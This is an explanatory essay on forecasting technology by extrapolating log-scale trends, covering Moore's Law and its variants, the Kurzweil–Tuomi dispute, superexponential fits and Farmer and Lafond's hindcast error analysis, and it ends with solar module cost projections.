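# Forecasting technology by extending straight lines on a logarithmic scale

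## Logarithmic charts, Moore's Law and forecasts built on them

To forecast a technology by trend extrapolation, a forecaster plots a measurable quantity, such as the number of components on a computer chip, year by year and assumes that the past pattern will continue. If the quantity has grown by a steady percentage, the forecaster usually plots it on a logarithmic scale, where such growth appears as a straight line that is easy to extend. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Chip makers have planned products around it, and writers on artificial intelligence have used similar lines to predict when machines will match people at most intellectual work. Critics and defenders of the method mostly agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what it implies.

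### Reading a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. If every notch doubles the value, the notches stand for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and it is simpler to label them with the exponents 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Gordon Moore labelled his chart of chip components this way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains in *The End of Moore’s Law* that a 3 on the chart's vertical axis means 2^3, or 8 components, and a 13 means 2^13, or 8,192.

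A quantity with a constant doubling time d, which starts at y₀, has after t years the value

y = y₀ × 2^(t/d)

Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. The slope is the number of doublings per year, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The yearly growth rate is 2^(1/d) − 1. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a Princeton CITP post, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that a bank account earning 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, an economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23, and a doubling time of 18 months corresponds to growth of about 60% a year. His point is that exponential growth is ordinary, but the rate of growth in computing is unusual.

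An exponential has no particular year in which it "takes off", because the apparent year depends on where the chart ends. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles annually. On an ordinary axis covering ten years, the chart rises to 1,024. The value in year 7 is 128, an eighth of the full height, so the curve looks nearly flat for most of the decade and steep in the last three years. If the chart covers twenty years, it rises to 1,048,576. The first ten years then fit into the bottom thousandth of the chart, and the curve seems to take off around year 17. In general, if the doubling time is d, then y(t + s) = 2^(s/d) × y(t). Moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same constant, which has the same effect as relabelling the vertical axis. An observer at any date therefore sees a flat past and a steep future. A particular year matters only if the quantity reaches some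 outside threshold then, such as the component count at which a whole processor fits on one chip.

On a logarithmic axis, a line that curves downward means the growth rate is falling, and a line that curves upward means it is rising. Felten doubts that much in nature or society has a rising growth rate. In a comment on Princeton CITP's post, Paul Christiano replied that the growth rate of human population rose over the long run, from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

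### Moore's two forecasts and the 18-month version

Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chip maker, when *Electronics* magazine asked him in 1965 to predict the next ten years of silicon components. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of transistors, resistors and other components printed together on one piece of silicon. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* that a piece of silicon in its package costs much the same whether it holds five components or twenty, so the cost per component falls as the manufacturer adds more. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component was 50 in 1965, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. He wrote that this number had roughly doubled each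 year.

Moore had very little data for his forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he first drew the line through five points in an internal Fairchild paper. EEJournal's *Moore’s Law and the Seven Devices*, following the museum's curator David Laws, identifies the devices as a single transistor from 1959 and chips with 7, about 18, 34 and 58 components from roughly 1962 to 1965. Brooks counts only four points because a single transistor is not an integrated circuit. Mollick (2006) reports, from an interview with Moore, that the last point represented a product Fairchild was still developing. Starting from about 2^6 components in 1965, ten annual doublings give 2^16, or 65,536, in 1975, and Moore's published figure was 65,000.

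Forty years later Moore told an interviewer from Intel, which he had since co-founded, that he had "blindly extrapolated". This is a little unfair to the article, in which he also calculated that the manufacturing tolerances of 1965 already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit on a quarter of a square inch. He argued that no physical barrier prevented better yields, and that a flat chip could shed its heat. These checks made 65,000 look possible, but he got the number and the date by extending the line.

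In the same interview, Moore said the decade had brought nine doublings instead of ten, so the outcome was about half the forecast. That difference is one notch out of sixteen on his chart, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* could fairly say that he was not off by much. But whether a factor of two is a small error depends on what the forecast is used for.

Moore (1975) returned to the trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* and split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines and spacings for about 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the silicon surface. He saw no reason for the first two to slow down, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four,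 because the best designs already came close to filling the available area. He concluded that the doubling time might be about two years by the end of the decade. The past contribution of the first two causes is roughly consistent with this, since a factor of 640 in sixteen years is a little over nine doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

Moore predicted the new slope correctly but got the timing wrong. He expected charge-coupled devices, a new kind of memory chip that he knew was coming, to sustain the old pace for a few more years. Mollick recounts that these memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them, so the slowdown came almost at once and component counts fell below the forecast. Still, in the 1975 paper, unlike the 1965 article, Moore examined what was producing the line, found that one of the causes was nearly exhausted, and predicted a change of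 slope that extending the line would not have shown.

The version with 18 months is not Moore's. He attributed it to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and the transistors also became faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. House's figure therefore describes a different quantity. It combines the growth in components with a gain in speed that, taken alone, would double about every six years. Over a decade the three rates lie far apart:

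| Doubling time | What doubles | Growth per year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (Moore's 1965 forecast) | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 100% | about 1,000-fold | about 10^15-fold |
| 18 months (House) | Computer performance | 59% | about 100-fold | about 10 billion-fold |
| 2 years (Moore's 1975 forecast) | Components on the most complex chips | 41% | 32-fold | about 34 million-fold |

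The mathematician John D. Cook points out that "doubles every 18 months" and "improves by a factor of 100 every decade" are the same claim, but the second sounds more impressive. People commonly use "Moore's Law" for all three rows. Felten takes it to mean 18 months and counts 33 doublings in fifty years, while Brooks illustrates the two-year version with 25, a difference of eight doublings, or a factor of 256.

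### From a line to a forecast

A reductionist forecast reads the future of a whole system off the trend of one measured part. Written out, the inference has five steps:

1. Pick a measure, such as components per chip or operations per second.
2. Fit a straight line to its past values on a logarithmic scale.
3. Extend the line to a future date.
4. Assume that whatever caused the past growth will persist until then.
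5. Convert the projected value into something people care about: performance at a task, economic value, or human-level intelligence.

Moore's 1965 article contains the whole chain in four pages. The measure is the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, the line runs through five points, and the extension reaches 1975. The cause that has to persist is engineering effort, which Moore expected to continue for as long as it paid. The conversion comes near the beginning, where he writes that integrated circuits will lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and personal portable communications equipment. All of that happened. The article projects 65,000 components per chip by 1975, but it gives no year for the home computer and no rule that connects one with that number of components. Moore predicted the products from his knowledge of electronics, and the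 line supported only the premise that components would be cheap.

Forecasts of human-level AI often depend more on the last step. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's computing power, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil combined many such curves into a "law of accelerating returns".

"Reductionist" here describes the claim that the future of the whole follows from the trend of one part. The word can mislead, because it also names a view about what things consist of. Everyone in this debate can accept that a computer is nothing over and above its chips and other hardware, and that a chip consists of transistors and wires. The forecasting claim needs two further premises. The other parts must keep pace or not matter much, and the input–outcome relation (the rule by which a change in the measured quantity changes the result)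 must stay the same or change in a known way.

House's 18 months is a small example of the difference. To forecast performance from component counts, he needed a second trend, the rising speed of transistors. In the early 2000s clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations, levelled off because faster chips ran too hot, but component counts kept doubling. Programs that could use only one processor no longer sped up as they had before, although computers were still made of the same kinds of parts.

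The end of a trend can also mislead forecasters. Fortune (2024) reported that the number of transistors on a chip no longer doubles every two years, but suggested that this matters little because better algorithms and specialised chips continue to improve computing. If that is right, a forecaster who took the end of the transistor trend to mean the end of progress in computing would have been as wrong as one who took its continuation to mean endless progress.

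### Why people rely on the line

The case for extending the line is largely that it has forecast better than experts have. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that transistor counts doubled about every two years for more than half a century, though Moore had projected only ten years ahead. He said in 2005 that he had never been able to see beyond the next three generations of technology, about six to eight years, and that he had several times thought the end was near, only for engineers to find a way around the obstacle. Few people were better placed to judge, yet extending the line would have been more accurate. Mollick describes the same error across the industry, which expected photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light, to become useless by the mid-1980s. Some companies developed expensive replacements, but photolithography remained in use for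 decades afterwards.

Outsiders underestimated the trend as well. Moore's 1965 article ran with a cartoon he had not asked for, in which a department store salesman offers "Handy Home Computers" near the cosmetics counter. Brooks guesses that the cartoonist was making fun of the idea, and notes that shops were selling such machines within about 25 years. People underestimate such trends partly because they tend to picture growth as a fixed amount per year, which falls further and further behind growth by a fixed percentage.

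Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, extends the argument beyond chips. Official forecasts repeatedly predicted that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The essay grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but criticises forecasters who assume the flattening will come just as they are writing. That criticism seems fair for solar power, but it is weaker as a general rule because the essay collects cases in which sceptics predicted the flattening too early. Its chart of airspeed records shows a trend that did stop, at about 3,500 km/h.

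The same selection affects Moore's Law, which is famous because it lasted. In the 1970s, when the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips were 3 inches across, Moore made a slide that extended their growth to 57 inches by the year 2000. He meant it as a joke about extrapolation, as he explained in an interview that Fortune (2007) covered. Wafers reached 300 millimetres, about 12 inches, far below the line but also far bigger than he had believed possible. His 1975 paper had noted that wafers were growing about as fast as chip area, which followed an exponential quite well, so the record of past growth gave little sign of which trend would break first.

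## Choosing what to measure and drawing the line

Before fitting a line, a forecaster has to decide which quantity to plot, which machines to include and where to start the chart. Each decision can change the slope. A forecaster who makes these decisions after looking at the data can often make a history with several bends look straight. Moore's Law is a good example of the problem because people have changed its measure many times.

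### From components to computations per dollar

Moore made the first change himself. In 1965 he used the chip with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he used the most complex chip. Ilkka Tuomi notes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that by 1979 Moore was calling the curve the "Moore's Law limit", and that most Intel chips on his chart lay between one and three powers of ten below it. The curve had come to describe the most complex chips possible, which is less useful to someone who wants to predict the typical chip.

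Other writers went further in the late 1990s. By Tuomi's account, some said that the processing power of a chip doubled every 18 months, some that computing power in general did, and some that the price of computing power halved in that time. These are separate claims, because processing power depends on how fast the components run and how the design uses them, while computing power also depends on memory, the links between parts and software. Prices depend on competition as well as engineering.

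When the trend line for one measure bends, the line for a related measure may still be straight. In the mid-1990s the number of transistors on Intel's processors was doubling only about every 54 months. The processors had included a little cache, a small fast memory, since the 486 series, but relied on separate chips for more. In 1998 Intel began to put this additional cache on the same silicon as the processor. A Celeron processor of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and the next version, a couple of months later, had 19 million because of the added memory. The trend in transistors per chip recovered, but much of the recovery came from moving memory from separate chips onto the processor.

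Kurzweil made the largest change by redefining Moore's Law as computing speed per unit cost. He plotted 49 machines and found that mechanical calculators and valve computers had also followed the redefined law, the Mail & Guardian reported. The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept this chart up to date. In *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), the seven newest points were all NVIDIA graphics processors, after thirty years of general-purpose processors. *122 Years of Moore's Law Tesla AI Update* (2021) added chips that Tesla and Google had designed for neural networks, and *The Moore's Law Update* (2024) extended the chart again.

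Jurvetson defends computation per dollar by arguing that it is what customers value. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer the measure to transistor counts, but the result depends on what counts as a computation. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists NVIDIA's H100 chip twice at the same price of about $30,600, with 6.5 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000 for 16-bit numbers and twice as many for 8-bit numbers. Changing the number format adds a doubling, or about two years of progress at the usual rate, without any change to the chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this by using 32-bit numbers throughout, but it understates what AI developers get for their money because they mostly use shorter formats. It also counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

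Published growth rates for "computations per dollar" differ accordingly. A 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, measured both instructions and floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions). AI Impacts' own *Recent trend in the cost of computing* followed the 95th percentile of performance per dollar up to early 2017. The research institute Epoch AI gives a rate for GPUs used in machine learning, and its *Chip performance per dollar* weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it.

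| Measure | Source | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per second per dollar | Sandberg and Bostrom, in AI Impacts | 1.7 years | about 60-fold |
| Floating-point operations per second per dollar | Sandberg and Bostrom, in AI Impacts | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| 95th percentile of performance per dollar, to early 2017 | AI Impacts | 3.7 years | 6.5-fold |
| Performance per dollar, machine-learning GPUs | Epoch AI | 2.1 years | 27-fold |
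| Performance per dollar of AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

Part of the spread comes from the rows covering different periods. But the first two rows come from the same study and differ only in the kind of operation. Over thirty years, the gap between them would grow to a factor of about 29.

People also propose new laws when they choose new measures. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law* reports Nvidia's claim that a single GPU became 1,000 times faster at running AI models within a decade. That is one doubling a year, the rate Moore gave in 1965 and abandoned in 1975. The claim may well be accurate, but it covers one company's products on one kind of job, and people began using the name after the fast growth had already happened.

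### Tuomi's test and Kurzweil's reply

Tuomi compared each popular version of Moore's Law with data. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. If the number had doubled every 18 months, a processor in 2000 would have had nearly 1.5 billion. The Pentium 4 had 42 million, so the forecast is about 35 times too high. The doubling time also lengthened, from about 22 months in the first decade to 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s and then 54 months for the Pentium families. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) doubled in a little over three years on average, and from 1982 they did not rise for about three and a half years. The industry's own 2001 roadmap defined Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months but used a three-year doubling time for its near-term processor forecasts.

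This is a strong case against the 18-month version. The two-year version does much better, giving about 52 million transistors for 2000, only a quarter too high after 29 years. So Tuomi's statement that Moore's Law "never was valid" is hard to accept for transistor counts, unless "valid" means that the doubling time never changes. The extra cache of the late 1990s does help the fit, though.

Tuomi's evidence on prices is more mixed. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating what each feature is worth. If a 100 MHz machine costs $500 more than an otherwise identical 60 MHz one, they value the extra speed at $500. Most of the studies available around 1990 found that adjusted prices had been falling by 20 to 30% a year. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but a price that falls by 20% a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls by 30%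 halves in about 23. He seems to have treated the falls as rises of the same percentage. His conclusion still holds for that period, because both corrected times are longer than 18 months.

It is less secure for the late 1990s. Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi calls this a halving every 24 months, but it is actually about every 16 months, which is faster than the rate he was rejecting. But Ariel Pakes estimated a fall of about 17% a year for nearly the same period, which would halve prices in almost four years, and some methods showed prices rising. Tuomi also concluded, more cautiously, that nobody knew how to measure quality-adjusted prices well enough to confirm a steady trend. That conclusion is better supported than his halving times.

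Kurzweil replied in 2003 with a comparison of two computers. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, 2014) quotes it. In 1967 he had used a computer at MIT that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. He had recently bought one for $2,000 that ran a billion per second. If the old machine cost $4 million, instructions per dollar had grown 8-million-fold, which is about 23 doublings in 36 years, or one every 19 months, before adjusting for inflation. Tuomi's list of irregularities does not explain away an improvement of that size. Kurzweil's position was also broader than the one Tuomi tested. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that his law of accelerating returns did not depend on Moore's Law continuing, because it rested on many technologies.

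Kurzweil also joked that Tuomi was trying to prove that progress in information technology was linear, which Tuomi had not claimed. Muehlhauser and Rieber conclude that the two men were using "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used the word so loosely that it would cover a quantity that has multiplied many times over at a changing rate. Growth with doubling times of 22, 33 and 54 months is exponential only in the loose sense, so most of what each man said about the past could be true.

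Forecasts need something close to the strict sense, because extending a line requires a particular slope. Kurzweil's two computers give an average slope over 36 years. They don't show whether growth was faster or slower at the end than at the beginning, so a forecaster can't tell from them which slope to use for the next decade.

### Components that left their trend lines

Muehlhauser and Rieber were responding to popular books that had left many readers thinking that all information technologies grow exponentially all the time. They plotted several components to show otherwise:

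- Processor clock speed left its exponential trend in 2004, while transistors per chip stayed on theirs as manufacturers put several processors on one chip.
- DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, followed an almost exact exponential in capacity per dollar for many years before slowing. A textbook that they quote shows the same pattern in capacity per chip, which quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.
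- SRAM, the faster memory used for cache, became cheaper very quickly from 1980 to 1990 and more slowly afterwards.
- Hard disk storage had become exponentially cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were then fairly flat up to 2014, when the data end.

Computations per dollar, by contrast, were still growing exponentially in their data. Kurzweil knew that clock speed had stalled and generally preferred price-performance measures, so these examples count more against his claims about "every aspect of information technology" than against his main chart. However, his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, included a clock-speed line for 2001 to 2016 that came from the industry's 2002 roadmap, and actual speeds fell far short of it.

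AI hardware also improves unevenly. Epoch AI finds that the computing speed of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data move in and out of memory) double about every four. At those rates, speed grows 20-fold in ten years, and memory capacity and bandwidth grow five- to six-fold. A forecaster who plots only operations per second will overestimate progress on any job that spends much of its time waiting for data.

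### How the chart hides a difference in slope

A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every three years grows about 10-fold. After thirty years, the first has grown 32,768-fold and the second 1,024-fold, a difference of a factor of 32.

The gap looks small on a long chart. Jurvetson's version of Kurzweil's chart covers an improvement of nineteen powers of ten. A factor of 32 is one and a half powers of ten, about 8% of the chart's height. On a chart printed 20 centimetres tall, two lines that started together would end about 1.6 centimetres apart. If both lines instead passed through the middle of the same thirty years of points, they would be only 0.8 centimetres apart at either end. Machines from the same year easily differ in value for money by more than that, so either line would seem to fit the points.

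The usual measure of fit, R², does not help much in judging whether the trend is straight. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years for fifteen years and then every three years for another fifteen, with no noise. The best straight line through the logarithms accounts for about 99% of their variance (an R² of 0.99), even though the growth rate fell by a third halfway through. Nearly all of the variance comes from the large overall rise, which a straight line captures. If the forecaster extends the line for ten years and the slower growth continues, the projection will be too high by a factor of about 2.7. The residuals, which are the gaps between the points and the line, give a better warning. The points fall below the line, then above it, then below it again, a pattern that random scatter would rarely produce.

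### What a fit on logarithms assumes about noise

The standard fit uses the model

log y(t) = α + βt + ε(t)

where α sets the starting level, β is the growth rate and ε is noise. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the added noise into a multiplier, so the model treats errors as percentages: a machine at twice the trend counts as exactly as far off as one at half the trend. That is usually sensible for data that span many powers of ten. In ordinary units the latest and largest values would dominate the fit, and Tuomi's first curve through Intel's transistor counts illustrates this. It came within 18% of the Pentium 4 but missed the Pentium II of three years earlier by about 70%, because the last point carried so much weight.

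If the noise is normally distributed on the log scale, the extended line gives the median outcome, and the mean is higher. If typical scatter is a factor of two in either direction, the mean is about 27% above the line. This difference matters more for budgeting total cost than for estimating the year a threshold will be crossed.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues list four assumptions behind the fit: the trend is linear in logarithms, the observations are independent, the noise has the same variance throughout, and it is normally distributed. They found that the first two failed in the data they examined. The observations are not independent because successive machines share designs and factories, and a good run tends to last several years. Twenty such points contain less information than twenty independent ones,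 so a forecaster who ignores this will report too narrow a margin of error.

### A century of data that bends upward

Nagy and colleagues tested six series: storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with a matching series for performance per unit of cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. To allow for curvature they replaced the straight line with

log y(t) = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt))

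and let the noise at nearby dates be correlated. When λ is zero, this reduces to the ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, growth speeds up, and the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year. A λ of −0.03, for instance, would take about two years off the doubling time each century. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so they rejected the plain exponential every time.

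The result from Nagy and colleagues seems to support Kurzweil, who had claimed that growth was at least exponential and probably double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It can hold despite Tuomi's finding that transistor growth slowed down, because the two studies measured different things. Tuomi looked at three decades of one company's processors, while Nagy and colleagues looked at the best machines of any kind over a century or more, and the slope can fall in the first dataset while rising in the second.

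A straight line fitted to a whole series that curves upward lies below the most recent points and rises too slowly there, so its forecasts will be too low if the acceleration continues. Fitting only the recent decades gives a steeper line, but the forecaster is then assuming that the acceleration has just stopped. Extending the fitted curve is no better, because with a negative λ it reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible. Nagy and colleagues found the uncertainty about that date too large for the date to be meaningful.

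They could not settle on a replacement either. Two exponentials joined at a break also beat the single exponential in all six series, and a double exponential did nearly as well as the other curves. The candidates nearly coincide over the period with data but diverge widely beyond it. They warn that a curve's fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future, even when the comparison penalizes more complex curves.

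Later figures partly support this. The series used in the test came from a compilation published in 2006. AI Impacts later found that performance per dollar had doubled only every 3.7 years up to early 2017, whereas continued acceleration would have kept shortening the doubling time. The comparison is loose, because AI Impacts tracked a percentile and the earlier series tracked records. Epoch AI found a faster doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023, but it used yet another measure. The century of data is good evidence that the growth rate has changed, but it gives little help in predicting the next change.

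### Points, start dates and survivors

Like many technology charts, the six series contain only record-breakers, machines that no earlier machine had beaten. This is practical because it doesn't require a complete list of every computer ever sold, but it also makes setbacks harder to see. A series of records cannot get worse, so the years of higher disk prices after the Thai floods would add no points, and the slowdown would appear only as a longer gap before the next point.

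Forecasters also have to choose how to date each point. The 16-kilobit DRAM chip was available in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983, which Tuomi suggests is closer to the date when it was cheapest to make. Moore's original claim was about the cheapest chip, so the later date arguably fits it better. On a line that doubles every two years, moving a point by seven years is equivalent to changing its value by a factor of 11. Tuomi complains that most charts of Moore's Law lack an explanation of how the chips were dated.

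A trend line can mislead if it starts too early or too late. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that computing performance per watt probably doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but only about every 2.5 years by 2015. A line starting in 1945 would hide most of that slowdown. But a short recent window can be worse. A forecaster in 1998 who trusted the 54-month doubling time of the Pentium years would have expected about 11 million transistors on a processor in late 2000, roughly a quarter of what the Pentium 4 had. The start date also affects current trend lines for AI systems.

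Jurvetson warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They responded by using the statistical procedure to place the break between two exponentials. This removes one opportunity for bias, but they did not think it showed that the break was a real event, and they asked how anyone who allowed two trends could rule out a third.

The selection that is hardest to correct comes from knowing which technologies succeeded. Kurzweil's chart passes from mechanical calculators to valves, transistors and integrated circuits because those technologies won. The last point on Moore's 1975 chart was a technology that didn't win, the charge-coupled memory. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but reasoned as if it had 64,000, which was close to his old forecast. A chart drawn today would use a different chip for 1975 and the line would look much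 the same, but Moore had to pick his last point before he knew which memory would survive.

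## How large the errors of a projected trend are

Researchers test extrapolation fairly by hindcasting. They hide all the data after some past date, extend the trend using only what was known by then, and compare the projection with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, mainly to learn whether a forecaster could have said beforehand how far off a projection was likely to be. For the most part a forecaster could have, which is probably the best argument for extending lines. But the errors are large, and much larger than a line on a chart suggests.

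### A random walk with drift

An ordinary fit assumes independent noise, so a technology that is behind the line this year should be back near it next year. Farmer and Lafond let the departures from the line accumulate instead. If c(t) is the unit cost in year t, their model is

log c(t) = log c(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so a drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year. The shock n(t) is the random part of that year's change, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. If K is 0.15, then in about two years out of three the cost is within roughly 15% of what the drift alone would predict from the previous year's cost. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. A shock that raises cost in one year also raises the expected cost in every later year, because the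 model has no tendency to return to the old line.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost. They work out the average yearly change over the last m years, the fitting period, and apply it to each of the next τ years, the horizon. Over those τ years the logarithm of cost will actually change by μτ plus the sum of τ new shocks. The forecaster has only an estimate μ̂ of the drift and predicts a change of μ̂τ, so

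error = (μ − μ̂)τ + n(t + 1) + … + n(t + τ)

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the new shocks contribute τK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m yearly changes and has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying its error by τ multiplies that variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so these two contributions also add:

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

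At short horizons, most of the error comes from future shocks, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. Error in the estimated slope contributes as much as the shocks when the horizon is as long as the fitting period, and contributes more at longer horizons. If a forecaster extends ten years of data by thirty years, three-quarters of the expected squared error comes from the slope.

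### A ten-year example

Suppose a technology has a drift of −0.10 and K = 0.15, and a forecaster fits 20 years of changes and projects 10 years ahead. Then τ + τ²/m is 10 + 5 = 15, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √15, or 0.58. Because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same 20 changes, the multiplier for a 95% range comes from Student's t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, and is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96. The range therefore extends 1.22 either side of the projection on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^1.22, or about 3.4. The actual cost could plausibly be as high as 3.4 times the projection or as low as the projection divided by 3.4.

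That still assumes independent shocks, and in practice a surprise in one year tends to continue into the next. One reason may be that many of the series record yearly averages, which spread a sudden change over two years. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by writing the shock as n(t) = v(t) + θv(t − 1), where v(t) is independent noise and θ is the fraction that carries over. The term τ + τ²/m then becomes

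[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the value that best fit the data, the 15 in the example rises to 27 and the range widens to a factor of about 5.1 in either direction.

| How the forecaster treats the noise | 95% range, either way | Cost in ten years, if it is 100 today |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the line and states no error | none | 37 |
| Independent noise around a fixed line | 1.3 times | 28 to 49 |
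| Random walk with drift | 3.4 times | 11 to 124 |
| Random walk with drift, θ = 0.63 | 5.1 times | 7 to 188 |

The second row is what an ordinary regression would give for yearly changes of the same size. Its apparent precision depends on the independence that Nagy and colleagues found missing from computing data. In the third row, the technology has about a one in twenty chance of costing more in ten years than it does today, although its cost has been falling by 10% a year for two decades.

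The formula also gives a rough idea of how lucky Moore was in 1965. His points covered about six years, and he projected ten years ahead. The volatility of transistor costs in Farmer and Lafond's data is 0.24. If component counts were about as volatile, the 95% range for his forecast would have run from about one-eleventh of the projected value to 11 times it, even if the shocks were independent. He missed by a factor of two, well inside that range.

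### The hindcast

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, most of them from a database of published cost records at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 because the evidence that their costs had fallen was too weak. For each of the remaining 53, they took every run of six consecutive years, averaged the five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time of the forecast so that they could pool errors from technologies with different volatility.

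The size of the error differs greatly between technologies. The following table applies the formula for independent shocks to five of them, again with 20 years of data and a ten-year horizon. The last column converts each range into the number of years the technology would need to improve by that factor at its average pace.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | 95% range, either way | Equivalent in years of progress |
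|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geothermal electricity | 5% | 0.02 | 1.2 times | 3 |
| Low-density polyethylene | 10% | 0.06 | 1.6 times | 5 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 3.4 times | 12 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 7 times | 4 |
| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 22 times | 7 |

Polyethylene and solar modules have nearly the same slope, so a chart with only their trend lines would make them look equally predictable. In general, though, technologies that improve faster are more volatile. The line K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ| accounts for 87% of the variation in K, and Farmer and Lafond know of no reason to have expected this. The cost of a fast-moving technology in a given year is therefore hard to predict, but the year in which it will reach a given cost may not be, because its cost falls by a large factor in a short time. The 22-fold range for DRAM corresponds to seven years of progress, while the range for solar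 modules corresponds to twelve.

The actual squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but with independent shocks the formula underestimated them by about a factor of two. With correlated shocks (θ = 0.63), it matched them at nearly all horizons from one to twenty years, and the distribution of the errors differed from Student's distribution by about as much as chance alone would produce. Farmer and Lafond estimated the effect of chance by simulating cost histories that obeyed the model exactly and forecasting them in the same way. They needed the simulations because forecasts from overlapping years share most of their data, so 6,391 forecasts contain far fewer independent tests.

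They chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors fit the observed ones, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. The way the errors grow with the forecast horizon is better evidence, because a single value of θ had to fit twenty horizons at once. But when they estimated θ directly from the individual technologies, the average was only about 0.25, and the test on the spread of errors rejected that value. The series may be too short to measure θ well, or the larger value may be compensating for some other fault in the model.

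Forecasts improved as the fitting period grew, up to the 16 years reported in detail, as one would expect if the drift stayed constant. If trends often bent, including older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some technologies in the pool did change trend abruptly, but these breaks were not frequent or large enough to spoil the overall match. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that there is some evidence for it but much less data.

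The main weakness is how Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies. They tested each technology for a fall in cost over its whole record. A forecaster partway through that record could not have run this test, and so would not know whether a promising new technology belonged with the 53 or with the 13 that were left out. The 13 include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of 13% a year on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results hold when a random half of the technologies is removed, but this check can't reveal a bias that affects the whole set.

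### Solar modules since 2013

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future cost of solar modules, the factory-made panels of a solar installation. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Using 33 yearly changes in cost, they projected a further fall of about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2023, their formula gives a median of about $0.30 per watt and a 95% range from $0.07 to $1.25, in 2013 dollars.

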